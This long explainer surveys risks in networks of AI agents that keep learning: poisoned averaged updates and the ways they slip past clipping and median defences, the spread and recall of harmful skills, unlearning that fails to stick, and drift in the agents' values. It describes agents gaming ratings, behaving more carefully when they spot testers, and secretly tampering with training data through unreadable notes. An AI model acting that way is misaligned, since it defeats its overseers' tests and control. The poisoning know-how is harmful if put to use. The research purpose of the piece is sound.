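In nearly all of these experiments, the agents' weights stayed fixed. A 2024 experiment by Ju and others, which Hammond and colleagues describe, came a little closer to shared learning. The researchers altered one agent's weights so that the agent treated false information as true. The falsehood then spread as text through group chat and persisted where agents stored the conversation for later use, but the other agents' weights did not change. None of these studies shows a bad lesson passing from one agent's weights to another's in a network of lifelong learners. The rates at which such a network would pass on and repair bad lessons are still unknown.

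### How much can one participant change an average?

When agents average their updates, as in Hinton's scheme, one dishonest participant can change every agent's weights at once, without the attack having to pass from one agent to the next.

Suppose five agents each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest ones propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth proposes 1,000. The average is 200.8, and all five agents adopt it. Adding more honest agents doesn't solve the problem, because plain averaging doesn't limit the size of a proposal, so one agent can still move the average as far as it wants. With *n* agents, each proposal counts for 1/*n* of the average, so an agent can move the average by *s* by adding *n* × *s* to its own proposal. In a network of a million agents, it would add a million times *s*.

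Clipping sets one. The network chooses a maximum size *C* and shrinks any larger update Δ to fit:

Δ′ = Δ × min(1, *C* / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the update. One participant can now contribute at most *C*/*n* to the average, and *k* participants working together can contribute at most *kC*/*n*. With *C* = 2, the average in the example falls from 200.8 to 1.2. But the limit applies to each round separately, so if 1% of the agents push in the same direction for a hundred rounds, they can move the weights by as much as *C* in total without any single round looking unusual.

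Another method is to take the median, or middle value, of the proposals for each weight. In the example this is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the dishonest agent had sent a billion. As long as more than half of the participants are honest, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest proposals. An attacker can still shift many weights slightly by sending values within that range, so the median limits the damage but doesn't rule it out.

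Clipping and taking the median both reduce the influence of honest agents whose experience is unusual. Suppose four agents have seen nothing new and propose no change, while the fifth has just met a new kind of attack, learned a defence and proposes a change of 8. Plain averaging gives 1.6. Clipping at 2 gives 0.4, and the median gives 0, so the defence is lost. A hospital that treats a rare disease would have this problem in every round. A combining rule that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish an agent that has made a discovery from one that is lying.

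The main attraction of a shared-learning network is that everyone can benefit from what one agent learned first, but clipping and medians can suppress such lessons. A reasonable compromise is to use these methods for common skills, where many agents have relevant experience, and to keep unusual lessons in separate packages that other agents can test before adopting them. The designs of Ge and colleagues and of Nath and colleagues already keep skills separate to some degree.

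### Trusted groups and tests before use

The trusted groups that Soltoggio and colleagues recommend keep strangers out and give each agent fewer contacts, which lowers *b*. In one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the first affected agent could reach only one member of a six-agent team, and that member had to pass the message to the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the message than when the first agent could write to everybody. However, trusting a peer's honesty gives no protection when the peer is mistaken or has been deceived, and it can even make things worse. Agents in the Papadopoulos study were less likely to adopt a text when they believed it came from social media, so they would probably be less suspicious of a message from a trusted colleague. Separating groups also slows the spread of good lessons. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences that reduced the spread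 of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together.

Testing lessons before use, which Soltoggio and colleagues also recommend, is the better remedy because it works on mistakes as well as lies. The agent tries the new skill on examples with known results and keeps it only if the agent's performance holds up. This should catch most plainly bad lessons, such as a navigation skill that drives a robot into walls. Faults that rarely show are much harder to catch, and a clever attacker would choose one that almost never shows in tests. If a fault appears in a fraction *q* of cases, an agent that runs *m* tests finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵐ*. To reach the 90% in the epidemic example, an agent needs about 230 tests for a fault that shows in one case in a hundred, and about 23,000 for one in ten thousand.

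Agents could divide up the testing. If each of a thousand agents ran 23 tests that no other agent ran, they could share the results of 23,000 tests. But they would have to trust each other's reports and wait for the results before using the lesson, so the network would lose some of its speed advantage. If they all ran the same tests instead, a fault that got past one agent would probably get past every other, and testing would stop far fewer faults than the model assumes.

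Some lessons can't be tested quickly. An agent that receives a defence against an attack it has never faced can check that the defence doesn't break anything, but not that it works. Soltoggio and colleagues also want agents to check that new knowledge fits the agents' objectives. This check is harder to design than a performance test, because a skill can improve an agent's results while changing what the agent tries to achieve.

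### Spreading the repair

A network that spreads a bad lesson can also spread the correction. In robotics research by Shperberg and others, reviewed by Soltoggio and colleagues, robots that have taken a catastrophic action add it to a shared record so that other robots can avoid it. People working with machines in separate factories rarely learn from one another's accidents so quickly.

When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions, transmission to that agent almost stopped. It stayed that low even when the researchers tried to evolve new texts to defeat the warning. The repair also spread, because in many cases the warned agent persuaded the affected one to remove the text from its own instructions.

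A general warning would probably work less well in a shared-learning network. Agents in these experiments often recognised the text as suspicious because it asked them to copy it and pass it on. Agents that share what they learn pass lessons on routinely, so a false lesson needs no such request. A warning would have to identify the specific false lesson, so somebody would have to find the error first.

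The timing of a warning matters a great deal. In the example of a million agents with *b* = 1, suppose someone discovers the error after seven hours, when about 1,000 agents have it. If the warning starts from one agent, spreads at the same speed as the error and protects only unaffected agents, affected agents will continue to outnumber protected ones by a thousand to one, and the error will reach nearly every agent. If the warning also repairs affected agents, it will eventually correct the whole network, but it will need another 14 hours to reach half of it, and by then most agents will have been acting on the error for some time. This calculation assumes that receiving a correction is enough to repair an agent, which may not be true of lessons stored in weights.

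Warnings have to travel faster than ordinary lessons. The network could broadcast warnings to every agent at once, while new skills pass from agent to agent and are tested along the way. An attacker would want to use the broadcast channel, and a false warning could switch off a good defence everywhere in one step. That risk is easier to manage if a warning can only make an agent stop using a lesson until someone has checked it, and can never teach the agent anything new.

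## Could harmful knowledge be removed once it had spread?

Suppose an agent that tests software discovers a reliable way to break into hospital computers. It shares the method as it shares everything else, and a thousand other agents have it before anybody notices. Shutting down the first agent would not remove the method from the others. Soltoggio and colleagues compare the problem to the Internet, where information is already very hard to remove once people have copied it.

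How hard it would be to remove harmful knowledge depends largely on its form. It might be a file in a memory bank, a separate component attached to a neural network, or a change spread through the network's weights.

### Files

Harmful knowledge is easiest to remove when it is stored in a file. People can search a memory bank, read what they find and delete it. If the software keeps earlier versions, they can also see when an entry appeared and which agent wrote it, and remove that entry while keeping everything that came later. Removal is harder if another program regularly merges the lessons, as in the Minecraft experiment described earlier. The operator may then have to restore the whole bank to an earlier date, which also deletes every useful lesson added since.

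A search can also miss copies that another agent has reworded or turned into a program. Deleting a note doesn't undo what agents have already done with it, such as installing software on somebody's machine. But if people find and delete every copy, the agents no longer have the skill, because their weights never changed.

### Components that come off

In Ge and colleagues' system, agents store each skill as a separate package, so an operator could delete the break-in package from every agent and keep the other skills. Nath and colleagues' masks would be harder to remove, because an agent that has merged a borrowed mask into its own no longer has a separate mask to delete.

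Large language models get most of their knowledge from training, which mixes harmful and harmless material in the same weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two afterwards. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The researchers added eight new experts to every layer and trained the model further, letting hazardous texts change only the new experts and general texts only the old ones. They then removed the new experts and lightly adjusted the remaining weights to suppress any hazardous knowledge that was left.

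On a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%, removing the new experts and making the final adjustment lowered the model Qwen3.5's score from 83.2% to 32.4%. When the researchers put the experts back, the score rose to 80.8%, so those experts held most of the knowledge. The final adjustment also mattered, since on another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts without it lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%.

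The removal also took away some useful knowledge. Qwen3.5's score on a broad exam fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of that exam but accounted for 57–75% of the drop. Agents that had harmful knowledge removed this way would probably know a little less about medicine.

### Unlearning

Nobody can look up a skill that is spread through a model's weights and delete it, so researchers try to train it out, which they call unlearning. The goal is the model that would have resulted from training on the same data without the part to be forgotten. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which produces that same model, from approximate unlearning, which produces a similar one.

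The standard exact method is to retrain from scratch without *F*. This is very expensive for a large model and requires the original data. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) notes that rules requiring developers to dispose of training data can make retraining infeasible. It adds that retraining removes the effect of particular examples but not necessarily the concept behind them. A model that never saw the hospital method might still work it out from ordinary books on computer security.

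The operator of a lifelong learner could avoid retraining it from scratch by restoring a copy saved before the bad lesson arrived and repeating all the later learning without that lesson. If the lesson arrived on 1 March and someone discovered it on 30 April, the agent would have to repeat two months of learning, which it could do only if it had kept a record of its experience. Anything it received from other agents in those months might also derive from the bad lesson, so their operators would have to restore them too. In a network that shares a lot, exact unlearning could easily mean restoring earlier copies of almost every agent.

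Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, describe one common aim as choosing new weights θ that make this quantity as large as possible:

*L*(θ) − γ*K*(θ)

Here *L* rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted output, *K* measures how far its other answers have moved from the original model's, and γ sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. With too little protection for its other answers, the model loses unrelated abilities. Jin and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted material. It lowered Qwen3.5's dangerous-biology score to 25.0%, the same as guessing, but also lowered its scores to 28.1% on a broad exam and zero on school mathematics.

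### How much comes back

Even when unlearning leaves the rest of the model intact, the removed knowledge often returns. Jin and colleagues trained each model further, in the ordinary way, on 250 million tokens (word fragments) of data with the life-science material removed. The table compares dangerous-biology test scores for their removable experts and for RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal signals on hazardous text while trying to keep them steady on other text.

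| Model | Original | RMU, after removal | RMU, after further training | Removable experts, after removal | Removable experts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

With RMU, two of the three models regained nearly everything without being taught dangerous biology again. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that current methods tend to suppress knowledge rather than erase it, which would explain why it returns easily.

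Much less training can be enough to bring the knowledge back. In *DurableUn* (2026), 50 training steps on 200 unrelated examples raised a model's accuracy on material it had been made to forget by gradient ascent from 0.028 to 0.436. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that 16 steps or fewer recovered more than 30 percentage points for every leading removal method that had kept the model useful.

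Training on a different subject can also bring back forgotten knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget facts about ten fictional authors and then trained it on questions about other authors. When the new questions had the same form as the old ones, the forgotten names came back. Questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs had less effect. In a separate test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter. The model had learned the facts about the authors in an extra round of training, much as a lifelong learner would learn a new lesson, so the problem also affects knowledge added after a model's original training.

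Testing a model immediately after unlearning can be badly misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the methods that looked best before further training allowed the most forgotten material to return after it. Some rebounds are less alarming than they look, though. In one case, unlearning had severely damaged the model's general abilities, and further training raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so much of the improvement on the forgotten material was probably part of that general recovery.

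Researchers have made removal last longer, but usually in ways that make the model worse at other things. The method in *DurableUn* kept accuracy on the forgotten material at zero after the 50 steps, but with the same settings the model scored only 0.045 on the material it was supposed to keep. A gentler setting raised that score to 0.314, but it also raised the score on the forgotten material to 0.307. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that a model which resists relearning can also be much worse at learning new tasks, which would be a serious drawback for an agent meant to keep learning.

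The removable experts did best in the table, but Jin and colleagues left them attached during the further training and removed them again afterwards. The router could then send related text to those experts, and whatever they learned was removed with them. This suits a company that trains a model centrally and releases a cleaned copy. It is much less suitable for a shared-learning network, because agents that learn on their own devices would each have to keep the dangerous experts attached while learning.

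All these experiments used single models, and further training was a way to test the clean-up. In a shared-learning network, further training would be part of normal operation.

### One survivor among 10,000

Suppose a clean-up is very good, and each of 10,000 agents has only a 0.001 chance of keeping a working copy of the hospital method. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

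1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

or about 99.995%. On average ten agents keep the method. To bring the chance of any survivor down to 1%, the clean-up would have to fail in only about one agent in a million.

While sharing is off, the ten surviving agents might still break into a hospital, but their number doesn't grow. If sharing resumes and the method spreads at one transfer per hour, as in the earlier epidemic model, half the network will have it again in about seven hours. So the operator should clean the network a second time before reconnecting it. If the second clean-up had the same failure rate, and its failures were independent of the first's, it would leave an average of 0.01 survivors and a 1% chance of any. The operator could also teach the agents to recognise and reject the method, so that a survivor couldn't pass it on.

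Assuming that failures are independent is a simplification that can mislead in either direction. Suppose instead that the clean-up tool has a 99.9% chance of working perfectly on all 10,000 agents and a 0.1% chance of failing on all of them. Each agent still has a 0.1% chance of keeping the method, but the chance that any agent keeps it is now only 0.1% too. If the tool fails, however, every agent keeps the method, and running the same tool again won't help. Real failures would probably come in clusters, such as all the agents with one software version or all those that were switched off that day. Some owners might also keep a profitable criminal skill on purpose, which calculations based on accidental failures don't cover.

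### Who can stop the network?

If one company runs all the agents, it can turn off sharing, check its records to see which agents received the harmful knowledge, and restore saved copies of those agents. It can also repeat an approximate removal when the knowledge starts to return. McKinney and colleagues found that the weight change they had computed to unlearn something often still worked after the model had received further training, so a developer could apply it again with little computation. Only someone who controls the weights can do this. To choose which copy to restore, the company also has to know when the harmful knowledge arrived. A copy that is too recent will still contain it, while restoring one that is older than necessary will discard useful learning.

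In a network without a centre, nobody could order every agent to delete a harmful skill. Whatever the law required, thousands of owners would have to agree that the skill was dangerous, stop sharing it at about the same time and remove it from their own agents. Even without malicious intent, an agent that was switched off during the clean-up could reconnect a month later, still carrying the skill, and spread it again.

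Governments could try to shut such a network down by force. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic measures the United States might take alone against a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials could protect many computers, but the pulse might still cripple the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

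Shutting down the Internet would do enormous economic harm and probably wouldn't work completely. Networks connect through more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as private links and satellites. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. Attacking the system that turns website names into numerical addresses would be easier, since nine of its twelve root operators have their headquarters in the United States. However, other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the Internet.

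Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or use up its computing power. He thinks these programs might be more effective, but they are highly speculative, and one with enough freedom to succeed might itself be hard to control. He concludes that governments should focus mainly on prevention and on plans agreed before a crisis.

Vermeer's scenario is much worse than a network that has learned one illegal skill. Most owners of such a network would probably cooperate, and cutting the power to one data centre, a local measure he deliberately left out, might help a lot. But his point about containment still applies. Disconnecting the agents stops the skill from spreading but doesn't delete it from any of them, and it also stops a correction from reaching them.

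### Building recall in from the start

Harmful knowledge would be much easier to remove from a network designed for that purpose. Each lesson could carry a list of the earlier lessons it was based on and a digital signature showing who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. Agents could keep old versions of themselves and store new skills as separate modules. After discovering the hospital method, the operator or the owners could trace every agent that had received it and switch off that module without removing later lessons. Soltoggio and colleagues similarly suggest that labelling knowledge and isolating it in modules could make it easier to understand what agents have learned.

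There is some evidence that separation works better if it starts early. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers confined knowledge of biology to designated weights while the model was first learning it, so that they could remove those weights later. Unlabelled biology texts also mostly changed these weights. A module might therefore catch some harmful material that people had missed, although this experiment too used a single model, not a network.

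Modules would also reduce the storage needed to keep old versions. At two terabytes a copy, saving a trillion-weight model every day for a year would need 730 terabytes per agent. The adjustment numbers for one of Ge and colleagues' skills take up about 44 kilobytes.

Records help much less if agents blend what they learn. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents mixes in material from three others, chosen at random, every week. After eight weeks, a lesson that started in one agent would have left some trace in more than 99% of them. Even with perfectly accurate records, nearly every agent would be a candidate for recall. Many of the traces might be too weak to matter, but someone would have to test them to find out. Keeping the ability to recall lessons therefore requires limiting blending, which may reduce the benefit of sharing.

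Signatures don't stop people who want to keep a skill, either. An owner can copy a module and remove its signature, or train a new agent on examples of the old one's work. Attackers could also send false recalls. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* raises this problem for single models, where a request to unlearn something may be an attack. It would help if a recall only switched a module off until someone had checked the request.

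## Would the agents keep the values they were given?

For practical purposes, an agent's values are what it tries to achieve and what it won't do. Developers train them into the same weights that hold its skills. People can describe a harmful skill and test for it. A change in values is harder to notice, because the agent may do its job as well as before while pursuing a slightly different goal or refusing fewer harmful requests.

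Developers usually give a model its values late in training. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it to carry out tasks and behave well, which includes following instructions, telling the truth and refusing to help with crimes. Afterwards the developer tests the model, freezes it and releases it. Because the model is frozen, no later training can undo the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a 2026 series on agents that keep learning, calls this the last-mover advantage.

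Continual learning ends that advantage because the agent keeps learning after its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the weights behind an agent's refusals are not separate from the weights behind its skills. The forgetting that ruined the flower classifiers described earlier could therefore also ruin a habit of refusing. Filtering dangerous material out of a model's original training also becomes less useful, because an agent that keeps learning may pick it up later, and an attacker could supply it in pieces too small to look suspicious.

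The 2026 post describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. The agent could learn the wrong lesson from its work, revise its goals by thinking about them, or acquire new values from other agents.

### Learning the wrong lesson at work

During training, the developer chooses the tasks and can remove any that reward bad behaviour, but after release the tasks come from the agent's job, and the agent learns whatever gets good results. The post compares this with people at work. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others.

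What an agent learns from one task can also change how it behaves in very different ones. In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which lessons will have this effect.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in agents that improve themselves with no attacker present. One agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on a standard set of software problems and wrote down strategies that worked. They then asked it for harmful code, with its notes in the context. In another test, a program rearranged the steps of an agent's work to solve more coding problems. In the final arrangement, the agent wrote three solutions and combined them. The table shows how both agents responded to harmful requests, and how much adding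 a short safety instruction helped.

| Change | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on past work | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes on past work | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither change looked dangerous. The step that combined three solutions did harm because it favored detailed answers, and the most detailed malicious code was often the most harmful.

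Values can also change suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The conclusion was true, but high ratings are a poor reason for a shop to grant unreasonable refunds.

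When models trained their own weights, the decline was more gradual. Models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

These were single agents in artificial tests. In a shared-learning network, the refund lesson would spread to other agents, because its high rating would make it look worth sharing.

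### Does safety always decline?

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that no society of agents can keep evolving, be completely isolated and stay safe at the same time.

Their proof treats human standards as an ideal pattern of outputs, π\*. Let Θₜ stand for the weights of all the agents after round *t*. In an isolated society, each round's weights depend only on the weights from the round before, so

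*I*(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θₜ)

where *I* measures how much the weights reveal about the human standard. The reasoning is the same as for a photocopy of a photocopy, which can't contain more of the original than the first copy did.

The sign is ≤, however, so the society might lose nothing. To show an actual decline, Wang and colleagues also assume that the agents train on a limited sample of their own output, and that some safe behaviour has become rare enough for the sample to miss it. If the sample has *N* items and the behaviour makes up 1/*N* of the output, the chance of missing it is (1 − 1/*N*)*ᴺ*, or about 37%. Finally, they assume that behaviour missing from the sample tends to fade. These assumptions are reasonable, but they support only the paper's more careful conclusion that isolated societies "typically" become less safe, not the "always" in its full title.

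The definition of safety is also odd, because agents that gave the same harmless answer to every question would count as having moved far from π\*. They would have lost the variety of good human answers.

Isolation is the theorem's most important assumption here. The agents that Soltoggio and colleagues describe would work among people and keep receiving new data, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them. But outside information helps only if the agents learn the right values from it, and they could learn the wrong ones from information like the customer's high rating of the refund.

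The experiment supports a modest version of the claim. Agents running on a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned from one another for 20 rounds. When this learning changed their weights, the average harmfulness of their answers to a standard attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they became less truthful. Among agents that only wrote to a memory bank, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. The paper's examples from Moltbook add little support, since the site isn't isolated.

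### Agents that reconsider their goals

Thinking can change an agent's values as well. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of something simpler and broader. He compares it to a person with ordinary moral intuitions becoming a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The result might be good, such as more concern for animals, or disastrous, if the agent concluded that killing everyone would be the surest way to end suffering.

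The 2026 post gives several reasons why an agent might start to reflect like this. Its goals may conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unhelpful. It may face a case that no instructions cover. It may change its mind about a basic concept. For example, an agent that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would have to work out what to value instead. Developers may also ask it to reflect. In the document setting out the values it wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach values that Claude endorses after careful reflection.

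One objection is that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post replies that planning already involves questioning and dropping smaller goals, so a capable agent will have the habit. This shows that such an agent could question its main goals, but not that it would, which the post concedes is less obvious.

Reflection matters more in an agent that keeps learning, because the agent can save its conclusions and, in a shared-learning network, pass them on.

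In the small survey of AI safety researchers described earlier, eight of nine respondents expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven, one short of a majority, expected the goals of the first transformative ones to drift significantly as a result. These answers are compatible because an agent can reflect on its goals and keep them. One respondent thought that an agent with a single clear goal would have less reason to change it than one with conflicting goals.

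### Values that spread through memory

Memetic spread occurs when goals, values or habits pass from agent to agent through shared memory or shared learning. Coding agents that read and edit the same instruction file can already spread them this way. People can also pass them between agents. The 2026 post cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuaded users to publish text that would bring up the same persona in other people's chats.

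In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen describes the version of this risk that worries him most. In this scenario, nearly all copies of an AI have no wish to influence later copies, but a few develop one in unusual circumstances. Only those few have a reason to write about their values in long-term memory. Later copies read what they wrote, and some become more like them. Values that include a desire for lasting influence are therefore more likely to spread through memory, and Mallen thinks many of these are dangerous because they give an AI a reason to seek power.

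In his example, an AI occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Its response is usually trivial, but now and then it leaves a note, in a form people can't read, that makes later copies care more about AI welfare. Eventually this value becomes strong enough that copies secretly tamper with the next model's training data, even if no single copy planned this outcome.

Tests before release could easily miss the problem because the disposition would still be rare or absent. Testers could build an artificial memory bank as large as the real one, but it would lack the long history of agents choosing what to keep and reinforce.

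Mallen himself calls the risk "currently speculative". He had seen no clear example of it and did not know what kind of memory the values would spread through. A developer would probably notice and stop clumsy misuse of memory, and could reset the AI to its original state. Some kinds of learning also make it hard for an agent to pass on its values. If people rate an agent's answers and train it on the ratings, for example, they decide what to reinforce, and the agent has little opportunity to send its successors a message.

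In an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, text about AI welfare spread among Claude Sonnet agents, which is close to Mallen's example. But the researchers had planted the text, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would start such a process themselves.

### Selection without intent

Values can spread through a network even if no agent wants to spread them. Suppose 0.1% of agents have a certain habit, and in each round of sharing, agents copy it 5% more readily than the alternative. The ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it after *n* rounds is

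(1/999) × 1.05*ⁿ*

Half the agents have the habit when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142 rounds. Fewer than 1% have it for the first 47 rounds, but more than 90% have it by round 187. The habit reaches half the agents in under five months if they share once a day, or in six days if they share once an hour.

In a small network, luck matters more than a 5% advantage. If 0.1% of a thousand agents have the habit, that is one agent, and the habit would probably die out by chance. In a network of a million, 0.1% is a thousand agents, and chance makes little difference. Such a small advantage is also easy to cancel if somebody knows which habit to check for. Blocking 5% of its copies, while leaving other habits alone, would make it slowly decline.

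Agents may choose what to copy for reasons that have little to do with what is good for people. If they learn from whichever agent has the highest customer ratings, flattery will spread as readily as good service. If they use the notes that come up most often in searches, notes that mention many topics will spread more, whether or not they are accurate. Borrowing only from agents with higher scores, as in Nath and colleagues' system, works well when the score measures what people want, but would quickly spread the refund lesson when the score doesn't.

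### Inheriting another agent's drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual shift away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as maximising profit, but the agent also received emails and news reports urging another, such as reducing carbon emissions. The four models tested, all from 2024, drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the instructions only stated the profit goal. Much firmer instructions reduced the drift considerably.

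Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue the other goal temporarily before returning to their own. The longer this detour lasted, the more most of the agents drifted. The most likely reason is that language models tend to continue the pattern in their context, and a longer detour makes that pattern longer. When the researchers emptied the context but left the investments unchanged, longer detours no longer caused more drift. Clearing the context is easy to do for a model whose weights are fixed, but it would not work on an agent that had learned the pattern into its weights.

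Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost none of the drift seen in older models when they tested seven newer ones from four developers. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini, one of the 2024 models, had already steered away from its goal for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but across all the investment tests only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal.

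The result depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. In the investment tests, some of the drift came from agents that named the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. That looks more like an unfinished task than a change of values, though the fund still holds the wrong stocks either way.

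Agents in a shared-learning network would constantly build on the work of other agents, many of them older or weaker. The influence of those agents can also last after its cause is removed. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers gave one agent on a hiring panel biased instructions for two rounds. The bias spread to the rest of the panel and remained after the researchers withdrew the instructions.

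### Traits hidden in harmless data

The agents in those experiments could at least read what influenced them. But in 2025, Cloud and others reported subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. After this training, the student sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and others found this effect reliably in several OpenAI models and also found it in a small open model.

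The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. When the student adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher's numbers, it also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. A student with different starting weights would not be expected to change in the same direction. But *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites later work in which a set of merely concise answers carried biases between different families of model, and none of the defences tried reliably detected the biases in the data. Shared starting weights therefore seem helpful for this kind of transfer but not always necessary.

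Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. In one test, a student chose the wolf in 50.4% of answers after training, compared with 8.9% before. When they tested it without the standard opening instructions used in training, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA that takes less computation, but disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights.

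That is limited reassurance for a shared-learning network, because the effect appeared in conditions that such a network is likely to have. Agents from one company would probably have the same starting weights and similar standing instructions, and small sets of added weights are a convenient way for them to learn. The agents could also send each other the added weights directly, and a trait could then spread without a hidden signal.

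Traits more serious than a fondness for wolves can also spread through training data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that narrow training had made misaligned. Training the original model on this version's descriptions of itself made it misaligned too, while training it on an ordinary GPT-4.1's descriptions of itself did not. People who check shared data for dangerous instructions could easily let such descriptions through.

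### How a safety test goes out of date

When a government institute tests a frozen model, it tests the same model people will use, so the result stays valid until the developer releases a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how the result can stop being valid when a model keeps learning. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code. It then spends six months learning from its users.

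Some of these users are security researchers, and CodeBot learns more about breaking into computers from their legitimate questions. Others object when it refuses a request, usually with good reason, so it learns to give way. It may also learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more carefully. After six months, none of the original test results is reliable, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

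One remedy is to set a limit on drift and retest the agent if it moves too far from the version that passed. Comparing it with last week's version instead could miss slow drift. Suppose an agent starts by refusing 99% of harmful requests and loses 2% of its remaining refusals each week. A weekly check that allowed a 3% loss would pass it every time, yet after 26 weeks it would refuse only 59%. Limiting how far the weights move would not be enough either, since a small change can have a large effect, as it did when the refund agent went wrong after a single lesson.

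Developers could also log every update, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour to the lesson that caused it. They could keep the parts that produce safe behaviour fixed and let only the others learn, though an agent might still learn ways around the fixed parts. Regulators could monitor agents continuously instead of approving them once. But an agent that learns from the tests used to monitor it may become better at passing them without becoming safer.

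The Initiative also suggests looking inside the model after each update to see whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but researchers don't yet have mature tools for following such mechanisms as a model learns. Stephanie Chan made a similar point about the whole field in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, saying that many methods of testing and alignment assume one unchanging model.

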